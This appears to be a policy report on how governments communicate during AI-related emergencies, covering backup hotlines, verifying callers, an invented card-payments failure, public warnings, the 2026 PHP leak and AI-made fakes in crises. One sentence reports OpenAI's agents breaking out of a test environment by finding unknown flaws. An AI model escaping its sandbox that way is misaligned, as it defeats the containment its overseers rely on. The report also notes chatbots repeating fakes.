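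A digital signature does the same job for text. The sender's computer combines the message with a secret key to produce a short code. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the code belongs to that message, and changing even one letter makes the check fail. But a valid signature proves only that someone used the right key. The thieves who stole from Bangladesh's central bank sent payment orders over SWIFT, a secure messaging network for banks, using genuine credentials, so the orders passed the authentication check.

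If no electronic line is trustworthy, governments can send people. During the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy, the US attorney general and the president's brother, met the Soviet ambassador in person to discuss a settlement. An embassy envoy can often carry a written message to a ministry in the same city within half an hour. The ministry may know the envoy by sight, and an intruder in the phone system can't intercept the message. The envoy still needs instructions from home, so each embassy should have at least one link that doesn't pass through the host country's networks.

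Officials often won't know which of these faults they face. A dead line is obvious, but an intruder may listen for weeks before impersonating anyone. If officials suspect that someone has broken into a phone system, they should assume the intruder can both listen to calls and impersonate callers, and should stop using that system to discuss the response.

### The CATALINK proposal

The Institute for Security and Technology has designed CATALINK, a backup for governments' existing hotlines. The institute developed it mainly for countries with nuclear weapons, whose leaders might need to talk after an attack had destroyed ordinary networks. Each participating government would keep simple devices that send short encrypted messages. The devices would pass messages between them by satellite and several kinds of radio, so messages could take another route if one failed.

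The hardware and software would be open for anyone to inspect. This is probably the best part of the proposal, because neither China nor the United States would trust a device from the other that its own engineers couldn't take apart. A simple device also contains less software than a smartphone, and so fewer flaws. This matters more now that AI agents can find unknown flaws on their own, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke out of a test environment in 2026. Attackers could study an open design too, but secrecy is weak protection against attackers who can search for flaws as fast as these agents.

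CATALINK deals well with a failed line and fairly well with a tapped one. It would be less effective against an impostor, since someone could steal a device or force its holder to use it. It also would not make a reluctant minister answer, which was the problem in both 2001 and 2023, when American officials had working phones. The proposal also needs several rival governments to buy, distribute and practise with the same equipment before a crisis, and none is known to have adopted it.

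For AI emergencies, the devices would also have to go to different institutions. A president's office may not know which data centre is running a faulty model, while a national cyber agency or central bank might find out in minutes. Governments could start with a cheap trial in which a few central banks and cyber agencies test the devices every week. The trial would show whether staff still reply to the tests after six months, which better devices could not ensure.

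### Deception and fishing for secrets

A government might use an incident channel to lie. In 1962 Soviet leaders used Georgi Bolshakov, an intelligence officer who met Robert Kennedy regularly, to assure the Americans that Cuba would receive only defensive weapons. They were already sending nuclear missiles, and Bolshakov apparently didn't know. A government that had attacked a rival's power grid with an AI agent could call the rival and apologise for what it claimed was an accident, and the rival might hold back while the attack continued.

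The channel could also help a government collect secrets. Answering even an innocent question such as "How did you detect it?" might expose a country's monitoring methods. American officials would be particularly wary of describing a model's weaknesses to China, since in September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale.

Governments can limit these dangers by including in each warning only the facts the recipient needs to act. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could slow even these.

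A recipient also doesn't have to believe a message to benefit from it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 70% chance that an incident is an accident and a 30% chance that it is an attack. Its rival calls to say it was an accident. The rival would send that message in 90% of real accidents, but would also send it as a lie in 60% of attacks. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an accident rises only slightly:

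(0.70 × 0.90) / (0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.60) = 0.63 / 0.81 ≈ 78%

Now suppose the message includes a detail that the recipient can check, such as a command that stops the agent. An attacker would rarely give away a working command, so only 10% of attacks might include one. If the command works, the chance of an accident rises to 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.03), or about 95%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that warnings should contain something the recipient can test, and that the recipient should keep its defences up until it has done so.

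A government has less reason to act on a rival's request than on its warning. If a rival asks it to switch off one of its own models, it could lose a lot by complying, and the request might be a trick to disable something useful. A cautious government would preserve the logs at once but look for its own evidence before switching anything off. The channel is still worth having, because without it governments would have to judge each other's intentions from rumours and damaged computers.

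### The payments scenario: hour 5

In the invented example, two central banks won't ask their banks to disconnect the supplier's agent until their finance ministries approve. The duty officer's foreign ministry finds phone numbers for both finance ministries. The first ministry calls back through the central bank's published number to confirm the officer's identity, then approves.

A few minutes before hour 5, the cyber agency in the second ministry's country warns that an intruder might have broken into the ministry's phone system. At hour 5 the officer gets a call, and the screen shows the ministry's correct number. The caller gives the name of a senior official and promises approval as soon as the officer explains exactly how other banks locked the agent out.

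The officer therefore can't rely on the number on the screen, and a call back to the ministry would go through the same system. The officer ends the call without answering. The country's central bank uses a separate network and is 15 minutes' walk from the ministry, so the officer plans to send the bank a written message and ask an employee to carry a printed copy to the ministry. The check would take about half an hour.

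In the earlier estimates, each hour of delay reduced the benefit of a warning by 4 million if the emergency was real. If the chance of a real emergency is 30%, a half-hour check reduces the expected benefit by 0.30 × 2 million, or 0.6 million. Suppose that telling an impostor how the banks locked the agent out would cost 50 million, because the intruder could use the details to get back in. The check is then worthwhile if the chance of an impostor is above 0.6 / 50, or 1.2%. After the cyber agency's warning, the chance is clearly higher than that.

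The officer sends this message to the central bank, using the challenge list to prove who sent it:

| Part | Message |
|---|---|
| Known | Card payments failed in three countries at hour 0 and are still down. At one affected bank, an outside supplier's AI agent made the last change before the failure. Banks in all three countries have locked the agent out. The supplier says it also has customers in your country. |
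| Suspected | The agent may have caused the failure. We put the chance of a real emergency at 30%. An intruder may control your finance ministry's phones, and somebody using its number has asked us for security details. |
| Requested | Please carry this message to the finance ministry by hand. Ask it to approve a precautionary lockout of the agent at your banks, and ask the banks to keep their logs. Reply by hour 6 over the central bank's network, not the ministry's phones. |

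The officer leaves out the lockout method and the names of the affected banks, because the ministry can decide without them. The officer also keeps "known" and "suspected" apart, because "the agent may have caused the failure" could otherwise become "the agent caused the failure" as people forward the message.

At the ministry, the real official reads the printed copy and says that nobody there called the officer. The official approves the lockout, and the central bank confirms this at 5 hours and 40 minutes. The bank also passes on the ministry's question about who will explain the problem to shoppers, who will soon notice that something is wrong.

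## Choosing who speaks to the public and what they say first

When card payments stop working, shoppers want to know whether their money is safe, and many will believe whoever answers first. Before an emergency happens, governments therefore need to choose a *lead voice*, the person or office that will explain it to the public. The choice is awkward for AI emergencies because the company that best understands a failure usually has the most to lose from explaining it.

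### Candidates for the lead voice

The entries in this table are judgements about a typical AI emergency.

| Lead voice | What it knows | What people trust it for | What it may want to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government | What ministers have decided, but little about the fault | Showing that the government is taking the matter seriously | Slow decisions and disputes with other governments |
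| Emergency agency | Who is affected and which services still work | Practical instructions | Its own mistakes, including false alarms |
| Technical institute | How AI models fail, and perhaps this model | Independent expertise, if people have heard of it | Gaps in its evidence and its reliance on developers for access |
| Developer | The model's logs and recent changes | Details of its own product | Anything that could lead to lawsuits or lost customers |
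| International body | Which countries are affected | Neutrality | Failings of the governments that fund it |

Trust surveys are only a rough guide here, because they ask about institutions in general. In the OECD's 2023 survey of 30 countries, 39% of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government, while 63% trusted the police. A Pew Research Center survey published in 2025 found that 62% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly.

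Going by these figures, an agency with a practical job is a better spokesperson than a minister, and almost anyone is better than the developer. For a payments failure, the central bank is probably the best choice, with an engineer from the national AI institute to answer technical questions. The developer should still publish facts that only it has, such as which versions of its product are affected.

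A government may need more than one trusted person to inform the public. Researchers at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, think trust in the British government and police is so low that other people need to repeat official facts, according to The Guardian's *Community leaders can help curb false claims online after attacks in UK* (2025). After a failure of card payments, those people might be shopkeepers and bank staff, who will hear most of the questions anyway.

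### Why the person who declares need not explain

Few people have both the legal authority to declare an emergency and the knowledge and several free hours a day needed to explain it. Officials can divide the work, as they did after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. On the first morning, the state's lieutenant governor passed on the plant company's assurance that everything was under control. By the afternoon, he had to tell reporters that the situation was more complex than the company had led the state to believe.

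Two days later, the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles of the plant to leave. The same day, President Carter sent Harold Denton, a senior official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to the site. From then on, Denton explained the reactor's condition and the governor announced decisions about evacuation. Denton could say "I don't know" more easily than a governor, who might seem to have lost control of the state.

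The same division would suit an AI emergency. A minister could announce that banks must disconnect an AI agent, and an engineer could explain why. The two would have to compare what they plan to say before each briefing, because people will notice if the engineer describes a smaller danger than the minister.

### Seven departments in Britain

Britain has not settled who would lead on countering false claims. Seven government departments have some responsibility for responding to online disinformation. A researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, called this arrangement fragmented in the institute's *AI and the UK response to the threat of online disinformation* (2026). She also pointed to existing laws that nobody was enforcing yet.

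Several departments can sensibly share this work in ordinary times, since foreign propaganda and health rumours need different specialists. In an emergency, they have to agree on one account. If seven departments each write their own, there are 21 pairs of accounts that could contradict each other. If one department writes the text and the other six check it, only six comparisons are needed, and a ten-minute deadline for objections would stop any department from holding it up.

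Khan (2026), in *The fraying social contract and its implications for national preparedness*, found that British policy still doesn't treat the spread of information as a core part of crisis planning. The experts she interviewed mostly expected emergency services to handle the immediate response well, but she warned that officials underestimate how much false claims can worsen a crisis. In Governing's *How Emergency Agencies Can Manage a Storm of Misinformation*, American emergency managers advise telling every agency and politician who might speak publicly what the facts are and who is in charge.

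### Why people check a warning before acting on it

People rarely act on a single warning. They look for a second source, such as another broadcaster, a neighbour or a relative, which researchers call *milling*. York University's *AI-generated misinformation can create confusion and hinder responses during emergencies* distinguishes checking with officials and established media from checking with friends, family and neighbours. It adds that people take longer to confirm complicated information.

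Milling is reasonable, because a warning may be false or may not apply to the person who receives it. But it delays action, and an AI failure may leave little time to act. Officials can shorten the delay by making sure the second source people check agrees with the first. If the central bank sends its statement to banks' call centres and large shops a few minutes before publishing it, a customer who asks a cashier will hear what the central bank said.

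In 1990 the sociologists Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen reviewed decades of research on warnings and concluded that a good warning covers five subjects: the danger, the place, the time, what to do and who is speaking. In later experiments for the US Department of Homeland Security, longer messages worked better than the 90 characters that American phone alerts then allowed, partly because readers had less to look up.

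### Whether warnings cause panic

Officials often hold back bad news because they fear panic. Disaster researchers define panic as fleeing without regard for others, and have found it uncommon. Psychologists who collected accounts from survivors of the July 2005 London bombings, for example, found many descriptions of people helping strangers and very few of selfish behaviour.

However, people can overreact to a confusing warning. At Three Mile Island, the governor advised a few thousand people to leave the area, but about 140,000 did. Most of them had heard officials and the company contradict each other for two days, so leaving was a fairly sensible precaution.

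Bank runs are a more serious exception, and the most relevant to a payments failure. On 13 September 2007, the BBC reported that Northern Rock, a British bank, had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Customers withdrew about £1 billion the next day. At the time, Britain fully insured only the first £2,000 of a customer's deposits, so anyone with more had a good reason to join the queue. The queues shrank after the government guaranteed the deposits on 17 September. The guarantee gave customers a reason to leave their money in the bank, which a request to stay calm would not have done.

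### What a first statement should contain

A first statement should tell people what has happened, what officials don't know yet, what to do now and when the next update will come. Based on Mileti and Sorensen's list, it should also say who is speaking and which places are affected. Officials are most likely to omit what they don't know, because including it feels like an admission of failure. But including it makes later changes easier to accept, since officials never claimed to be certain.

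A promised update gives people a reason to wait instead of searching for answers elsewhere. Officials should give it on time even if they have learned nothing new. Erica Bornemann, a former emergency manager in Vermont, told Governing that if managers go more than a day without a press conference in a large disaster, someone else is writing the story for them. For a card failure, hourly updates make more sense.

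CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026) is a real example of such a statement. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, published it on the evening of 20 October 2026, when it knew only that a widely used programming language had two serious flaws:

- **What had happened:** PHP's developers had announced a release to fix two critical flaws.
- **What nobody outside had been told:** the technical details. CERT-EU wrote that the flaws "could affect" every version since PHP 5 and linked to its source for that claim.
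- **What to do:** find every application that uses PHP, prepare to update it, and consider disconnecting it from the internet if a quick update was impossible.
- **What would come next:** the fixes, at 14:00 UTC the following day.

This was written for technicians. A shopper would need fewer facts and simpler instructions, but the structure would be the same.

### Southport and Liverpool

Two attacks in north-west England have become the standard British example of why police should release facts quickly.

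| | Southport, 29 July 2024 | Liverpool, 26 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A knife attack at a children's dance class killed three girls | A car hit spectators at a football parade and injured more than 100 people |
| Suspect | A 17-year-old, whose name the law protected | A 53-year-old man |
| First police description | The same day: his age, his village and his birth in Cardiff | Within about two hours: a "53-year-old white British man" from the area |
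| False claims | By late afternoon, a false name and a claim that he was a Muslim immigrant | False claims about the driver |
| Aftermath | A riot the next evening, then days of disorder in many towns | No comparable disorder |

After the Southport attack, a false name for the suspect spread faster than anyone corrected it. By 3 pm the next day, X users had mentioned it more than 30,000 times, according to ISD's *From rumours to riots* (2024). A judge allowed the media to publish the suspect's real name on 1 August, three days after the attack. MPs on the Home Affairs Committee later concluded that limits on what police could disclose had "created an information vacuum" (The Independent, 2025). The police inspectorate similarly warned that if police don't keep communicating the facts, "others will take over the narrative" (quoted in Tobitt, *Police told to do better to fill information void*,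 2025).

CETaS thinks the quick statement in Liverpool reduced the risk of unrest, and that consistent messages from councillors, emergency services and community leaders reinforced it. This is plausible, but differences between the two cases weaken the comparison with Southport. In Southport, the victims were young children and three of them died. Police there also released some facts on the first day, including that the suspect was born in Cardiff, but many people ignored them. The Liverpool statement helped largely because it said the suspect was white and British, which gave anti-immigrant campaigners little to exploit. An equally quick statement about an immigrant suspect might have increased the risk of unrest.

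The statement didn't stop false claims in Liverpool either. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fuelling hate* (2025) found that X amplified false claims about the crash, as it had done after Southport, and left the vast majority of them without a fact-check. The police statement probably helped most by giving journalists and local leaders an answer to repeat.

Releasing a suspect's ethnicity once also makes people suspicious when police don't release it the next time. The same could happen with AI. If a government rules out AI in its first statement about every large outage, people will take a later statement that doesn't mention AI as confirmation that AI was the cause. It would be safer to include a line on the suspected cause in every first statement, even if that line is "we don't know".

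### The Hawaii missile alert

At 8:07 am on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false warning that a ballistic missile was on its way, that people should seek shelter immediately and that this was not a drill. An employee of the state's emergency agency had mistaken an exercise for a real threat, according to *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error* in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The agency did not require a second person to confirm an alert before it went out.

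The governor, David Ige, learned within about two minutes that the alert was false. The agency first told the public on social media at 8:20, 13 minutes after the alert. Ige posted his own correction at 8:24 and later admitted that he hadn't known his Twitter login. Phones received a correction only at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. The agency had written a missile warning in advance but not a correction, and staff also stopped to ask the federal government whether they were allowed to send one.

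Meanwhile, people did what the research on milling predicts. So many people called the emergency number that many calls failed to connect, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*. A Federal Communications Commission official told the Senate that the alert had caused "widespread panic" (McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*). Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention analysed tweets from those 38 minutes and found plenty of fear, but also people trying to find out whether the alert was genuine and passing on what they knew. After the correction, more people complained that they hadn't known what to do and no longer trusted the authorities. The study can't show how common panic was, because it leaves out anyone who was too frightened to tweet.

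Officials can avoid most of this delay by writing the correction before they send the alert. They should also send the correction over every channel that carried the alert, because someone who saw the alert on a phone may never look at the agency's social media page.

### The PHP leak of October 2026

About 70% of websites run on PHP. In August 2026, researchers using AI tools showed that two flaws in it could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. PHP's developers spent the next two months preparing fixes and planned to reveal the flaws only when the fixes were ready.

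| Date (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | The security firm Calif and OpenAI separately report the more serious flaw |
| 17 October | First known attempts to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' identification numbers circulate online |
| 21 October, 13:40 | PHP releases the fixes |
| 22 October | German, Dutch and Japanese officials know of no successful break-in |
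| 28 October | News of a break-in at a network linked to the US government |
| 19 November | PHP releases more fixes, because one of October's was incomplete |

The numbers leaked 22 hours and 40 minutes before the fixes came out. Until then, PHP's developers could confirm a serious problem but couldn't give users the fixes, and describing the flaws would have helped attackers. Redmond (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* that the developers announced a release time and reserved the right to publish sooner if details leaked. They released the fixes 20 minutes before the announced time and a day earlier than they had originally planned.

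Other organisations made the wait riskier. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working. According to PHP's developers, the software distributor Chainguard then released a version containing the fix before everyone else had it, so attackers could study it. Anyone who plans to keep an AI incident quiet until a remedy is ready should assume that one of the dozens of organisations involved will reveal it early, and should have a short statement ready.

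The instructions were hard to follow. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes website operators spending the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed. The fixes covered only versions from 8.2 onwards. Greig cites a count of at least 758,000 internet addresses running versions too old to receive updates, so an instruction to "update now" was useless to their owners. A good instruction explains how to check whether it applies, what to do if it can't be followed and how to know when the work is finished.

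The early reassurance was also soon out of date. On 22 October, officials in three countries said they knew of no successful attack (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Six days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and hit targets in four countries. The officials hadn't lied, but many readers would have taken their statement to mean that no attack had succeeded. Such a statement needs to give the time it was made and say that the search is continuing.

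Hundreds of websites and some Japanese banks went offline as a precaution on 21 October. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the response was an overreaction. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, thinks the secrecy mostly held and prevented a wave of break-ins, but that everyone was also lucky because the flaws were hard to exploit. CERT-EU's advice to consider disconnecting seems reasonable, because on 20 October only a small group could have known how hard the flaws were to exploit.

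### When to name AI as a suspected cause

"AI was involved" can mean several things. In the PHP case, AI tools helped defenders find the flaws. In other cases, an attacker might use AI, or an AI agent might cause damage by mistake. Officials who mention AI in a statement should specify which of these they suspect, because the public would need to respond differently to each.

Companies also have an interest in how people describe AI's role. OpenAI said that advanced AI had found the PHP flaws before attackers did (Constantin, in *PHP2Shell*, 2026). That may well be true, but it leaves out an earlier discovery. The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that funds PHP's developers, explained in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) that one of those developers had found the first signs of the problem in 2024, and that indecision and a shortage of staff had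 delayed a fix. The foundation called this "a structural failure". Its post shows that a developer can give an honest account, though the foundation also had something to gain, since the same post asked companies for money.

Naming AI as the cause too early can mislead people long after a correction. In a 1994 experiment, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers still blamed the paint and gas when they explained the fire. They did so less if the correction also supplied another cause, such as arson. An official who rules out AI but can't yet name another cause should therefore expect many people to keep blaming AI.

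Early naming can also do direct harm. Hospitals might disconnect a tool they need, and engineers might stop looking for other causes. But officials who wait too long look as if they are protecting a company. Even a fairly harmless incident can cause anger if disclosure is slow, as OpenAI found in Australia. People who learn of a suspicion from a leak may reasonably wonder what else officials know.

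Officials should say at once that they suspect AI if people need the information to protect themselves, for instance because they use the same agent at work. Otherwise, when to say so depends on how strong the evidence is and how many people already know. Officials can wait an hour for a test if only three engineers share the suspicion, but if fourteen governments share it, it will probably be in the news before the hour is up.

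### The payments scenario: hour 6

In the invented example, it is 4 pm in Britain, six hours after card payments failed. The banks have posted notices about "technical problems", but no official has explained anything. The central bank could have published the first line of a statement within the first hour, because that line only had to confirm that cards weren't working.

The three central banks agree that each will speak in its own country and use the same text. In Britain, a deputy governor will explain the failure, and the finance minister will announce any government decisions. They still have to decide whether to mention the AI agent.

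Suppose the officials put the chance that the agent caused the failure at 60%. This is separate from the 30% chance of a real emergency, because the agent could have caused a fault that banks can fix routinely. If they name the agent and it did not cause the failure, needless disconnections will cost 50 million, so naming it has an expected cost of 0.40 × 50 million, or 20 million. If they stay silent and the suspicion leaks, lost trust will cost 40 million. Central banks in fourteen countries now know about the suspicion, so the officials put the chance of a leak at 70%. Silence then has an expected cost of 28 million, and naming the agent is the better choice. If so few people knew that the chance of a leak were only 20%, the expected cost of silence would be 8 million and the officials should wait.

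| Part | First statement, 4 pm |
|---|---|
| What has happened | This is the central bank. Card payments have been failing in Britain and two other countries since about 10 am. As of 4 pm, we have found no sign that anyone's balance has changed. We are still checking. |
| What we don't know | We don't know the cause or when cards will work again. At one bank, an outside supplier's AI software made the last change before the failure. It may have caused the problem by mistake, or it may have had nothing to do with it. Banks have disconnected it as a precaution. |
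| What to do now | Pay with cash if you have it. Cash machines are working. If you need prescription medicine, pharmacies have agreed to supply it today and take payment later. Never give your PIN or password to anyone who contacts you about this. |
| Next update | 5 pm, even if nothing has changed. |

The statement leaves out the supplier's name because shoppers can't use it, and the supplier's customers have already received private warnings. It also does not tell people to stay calm, because the lines about cash machines and medicine give them better reasons not to empty their accounts.

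The deputy governor's staff write a correction before the statement goes out, with a blank for the real cause. Suppose engineers discover at 7 pm that the agent was innocent and that an expired security certificate, a digital file that computers use to identify each other, had stopped the payments. The staff could then publish this:

| Part | Correction, 7 pm |
|---|---|
| What caused the failure | An expired security certificate on a network that the banks share stopped card payments today. |
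| What we got wrong | At 4 pm we said that a supplier's AI software might have been the cause. It was not. We mentioned it because it had made the last change at one bank. |
| What to do now | You don't need to do anything. Engineers are replacing the certificate, and banks will reconnect the software tonight. |
| Next update | 8 pm, on when cards will work again. |

The correction would start with the real cause, so that people have an explanation to replace the old one. The same deputy governor would read it out, and it would go to every shop and call centre that received the first statement.

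At 4 pm nobody has found such a certificate, and the agent is still under suspicion. The central bank publishes the first statement on its website and social media accounts. The statement has to compete with a forged video of the bank's governor that has been spreading since hour 3.

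## Getting true messages through when false ones spread

In an emergency, official statements reach people through the same phones and social media feeds that carry forgeries. CETaS, the security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, studied this problem in *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, published in February 2026. According to Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, the CETaS researchers reviewed earlier work, interviewed 25 experts and simulated a security incident involving AI. They found at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025 in which AI helped to mislead the public.

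### What AI fakes did in 15 crises

After the attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, some people used AI to invent evidence. A fake image that seemed to show a survivor staging his injuries received more than 10 million views, according to *Riot Starter*, a summary by one of the CETaS researchers (Stockwell, 2026). A fake video showed Krissy Barrett, the head of Australia's federal police, announcing that four Indian nationals had been arrested, according to GNET (2026), a research network on extremism.

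AI also helped false claims spread. The website that first published a false name for the Southport suspect came from a service that offers AI-written articles to people seeking passive income. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news after major incidents* reports about 2,089 AI-generated news sites in 16 languages.

Chatbots then misled people who were trying to check. Grok, the chatbot on X, said a genuine London police video of a protest was fake, and that claim received two million views. It also treated a fake Bondi image as authentic. The Standard's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* reports that when another user asked about real footage from Bondi, Grok answered that it showed a cyclone. Stockwell explains that a chatbot has no training data about an event that has just happened, so it searches the web and repeats whatever it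 finds, often without indicating any uncertainty.

The study has better evidence of how far fakes spread than of what people did after seeing them. A view count includes people who scrolled past or didn't believe what they saw. The researchers also looked for crises in which AI had played a part, so their 15 cases can't show how often AI plays a part in crises. Stockwell has said there is no evidence of AI directly changing an election result, and that AI tools produced only about 4–5% of the disinformation in the 2024 European elections (Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*).

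Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, assessed 112 items that the charity Full Fact had checked. They judged that 46 had a real potential for harm and that the other 66 had little or none, in 24 cases because too few people believed them. Nobody measured the harm the items actually did. Full Fact was certain that AI had played a role in only 33 of the 112.

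Better evidence that false messages can lead people to move their money comes from before generative AI. On 27 June 2014, after emails and texts claimed that Bulgaria's First Investment Bank was in trouble, customers withdrew about 800 million lev, more than $500 million, within hours. The central bank had taken over another large bank a week earlier, so the claim was easy to believe. A forged video would probably do the most damage when people can already see that something is wrong.

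### The Iran war and Hurricane Melissa

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Over the next two weeks, the *New York Times* counted more than 110 different AI fakes about the war, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. A fake video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv appeared in more than 300 posts, and another of Dubai's Burj Khalifa in flames received tens of millions of views, according to BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team. Cyabra's *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online* (2026) reports that one coordinated campaign received more than 145 million views in under two weeks, though Cyabra sells tools for detecting such campaigns and has an interest in reporting large numbers.

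Some fakes also got past professional editors. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* removed several very likely AI-generated pictures that it had received through photo agencies. Meanwhile, real evidence became scarcer as Planet Labs, a satellite company, lengthened its delay in releasing detailed images of the region from four days to two weeks.

As Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica in October 2025, journalists at the news agency AFP found dozens of AI fakes about the storm, according to The Standard's *AI generated fakes proliferate as Hurricane Melissa nears Jamaica*. The best known showed sharks in a hotel pool, which probably did little harm. Others showed local people swimming, boating and partying, which could have persuaded viewers that the storm wasn't dangerous. No study appears to have measured whether anyone ignored a warning because of the fakes.

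Many misleading clips were made without AI. PolitiFact's *These clips don't show Hurricane Melissa in Jamaica* traced a TikTok compilation to old footage from places such as Oklahoma, Italy and Mexico. The compilation had 1.8 million views before the hurricane reached land. Officials who prepared only for AI forgeries would miss old footage presented as new.

### How each channel can fail

| Channel | Main strength | How it fails |
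|---|---|---|
| Phone alerts | Reach most phones in an area within minutes | Officials send them late, masts lose power, or phones are old or switched off |
| Radio and television | Radios can run on batteries, and people know the presenters | A software failure takes a station off the air, or intruders get into its equipment |
| Official websites | Hold the full, current text | Too many people visit at once, or the internet is down |
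| Social platforms | Many people are already looking at them | Attackers take over official accounts, and fakes appear beside true posts |
| Chatbots | Answer individual questions in many languages | Repeat fakes and give out-of-date answers |
| Local leaders | Can answer questions in person | Reach people slowly and may pass on rumours if nobody gives them the facts |

Most modern phone alerts use *cell broadcast*. A mast transmits one message, and every compatible phone in range displays it. The phone company doesn't need anyone's number, and calls on a busy network don't delay the message. But an official still has to decide to send it. During the floods of 29 October 2024, which killed more than 220 people, the regional government of Valencia in Spain sent its alert at 8:11 pm, hours after some towns had started to flood.

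Radio is the best backup in a power cut. When almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity on 28 April 2025, many mobile networks failed too, and people gathered around battery radios in the street. But broadcasters can also fail or be hacked. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 took Sky News off the air in Britain for part of a morning. In 2013, intruders used a Montana television station's alert equipment to announce that the dead were rising from their graves, and a more plausible message could have done real harm.

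People can't check a website during an internet blackout. Blackouts during the 2025 war between Israel and Iran left information gaps that misleading AI media could quickly fill, according to an analysis by WITNESS, a human rights group. Social media accounts can be stolen, which gives the thief access to the account's whole audience. On 9 January 2024, an intruder used the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission to announce falsely that the agency had approved a new kind of bitcoin investment. The price of bitcoin rose until the agency denied the announcement. The agency did approve the investments the next day, so people had to believe the same news they had just learned to distrust.

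### Why people need to hear a message twice

Officials usually count how many people receive a message at least once. But people tend to look for a second source before they act, so officials should also count how many receive it twice.

Suppose phone alerts reach 80% of people, radio reaches 40% and shop staff reach 30%, independently of one another. About 8% of people would hear nothing (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.7), 43% would hear from exactly one source, and only 49% would hear from two or more. Adding a fourth independent channel that reaches half the population would cut the share who hear nothing from 8% to 4%. It would have a larger effect on the share who hear from at least two sources, raising it from 49% to 70%.

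Sending a message through several channels works only if the channels are independent. A bank's app, its website and its X account may all depend on the same internet connection and the same three employees. Printed notices in shop windows would add more than another social media account, even though they reach fewer people.

### Proving that a message is official

In December 2021, customers of the Singaporean bank OCBC received scam texts that appeared in the same thread as the bank's genuine messages. About 790 people lost a total of S$13.7 million. The scammers had entered the bank's name as the sender, which phone networks then allowed. Since January 2023, organisations have had to register any name they use to send texts in Singapore, and phones show texts from unregistered names as "Likely-SCAM". This stops scammers from using a bank's name on ordinary networks, but they can still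 use it on another app or through a portable transmitter that bypasses the phone company.

The digital signatures that governments can use between themselves can also protect public statements. Here is how a central bank might send a signed statement to a radio station, using very small numbers:

1. The bank's computer turns the statement into a fingerprint, a number that changes if anyone alters a letter. Suppose the fingerprint is 4.
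2. The bank has a secret key, 7, and has published two numbers, 3 and 33. It raises the fingerprint to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature.
3. The station receives the statement and the signature. It raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4.
4. The station works out the fingerprint of the statement it received. If that is also 4, the statement is genuine.

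Real keys have more than 600 digits, so nobody can work out the secret number from the published ones. The station needs to get the published numbers from a reliable source beforehand, or a forger could supply their own.

Digital signatures don't help someone who receives only a screenshot of a signed statement. A screenshot is a new image file, without the original text data or the signature. A forger can also add a green tick to make a false statement look verified. A missing signature doesn't prove that a screenshot is false, because a screenshot of the genuine statement would lack one too. Signatures are most useful between organisations whose computers check them automatically, such as a central bank and a broadcaster.

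American agencies sign each emergency phone alert before it goes to the phone companies, but phones don't check a signature on what they receive from the mast. In 2019, researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder showed in the laboratory how to exploit this gap. They estimated that four portable one-watt transmitters could send a fake presidential alert to almost everyone in a 50,000-seat stadium, with a 90% success rate. Signatures also don't prevent honest mistakes by legitimate senders, such as the false missile alert that Hawaii's emergency agency sent in 2018.

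*Content credentials* apply the same idea to pictures and video. Under the C2PA standard, the camera or editing program attaches a signed record of who made the file, which tool they used and what they changed. Many platforms remove that record when someone uploads the file, and a screenshot doesn't preserve it. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) found that Meta could automatically label only still images. For video and audio, the company relied mostly on users to disclose that they had used AI. The board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, was also concerned by reports that Meta applied the standard inconsistently to the output of its own AI tools.

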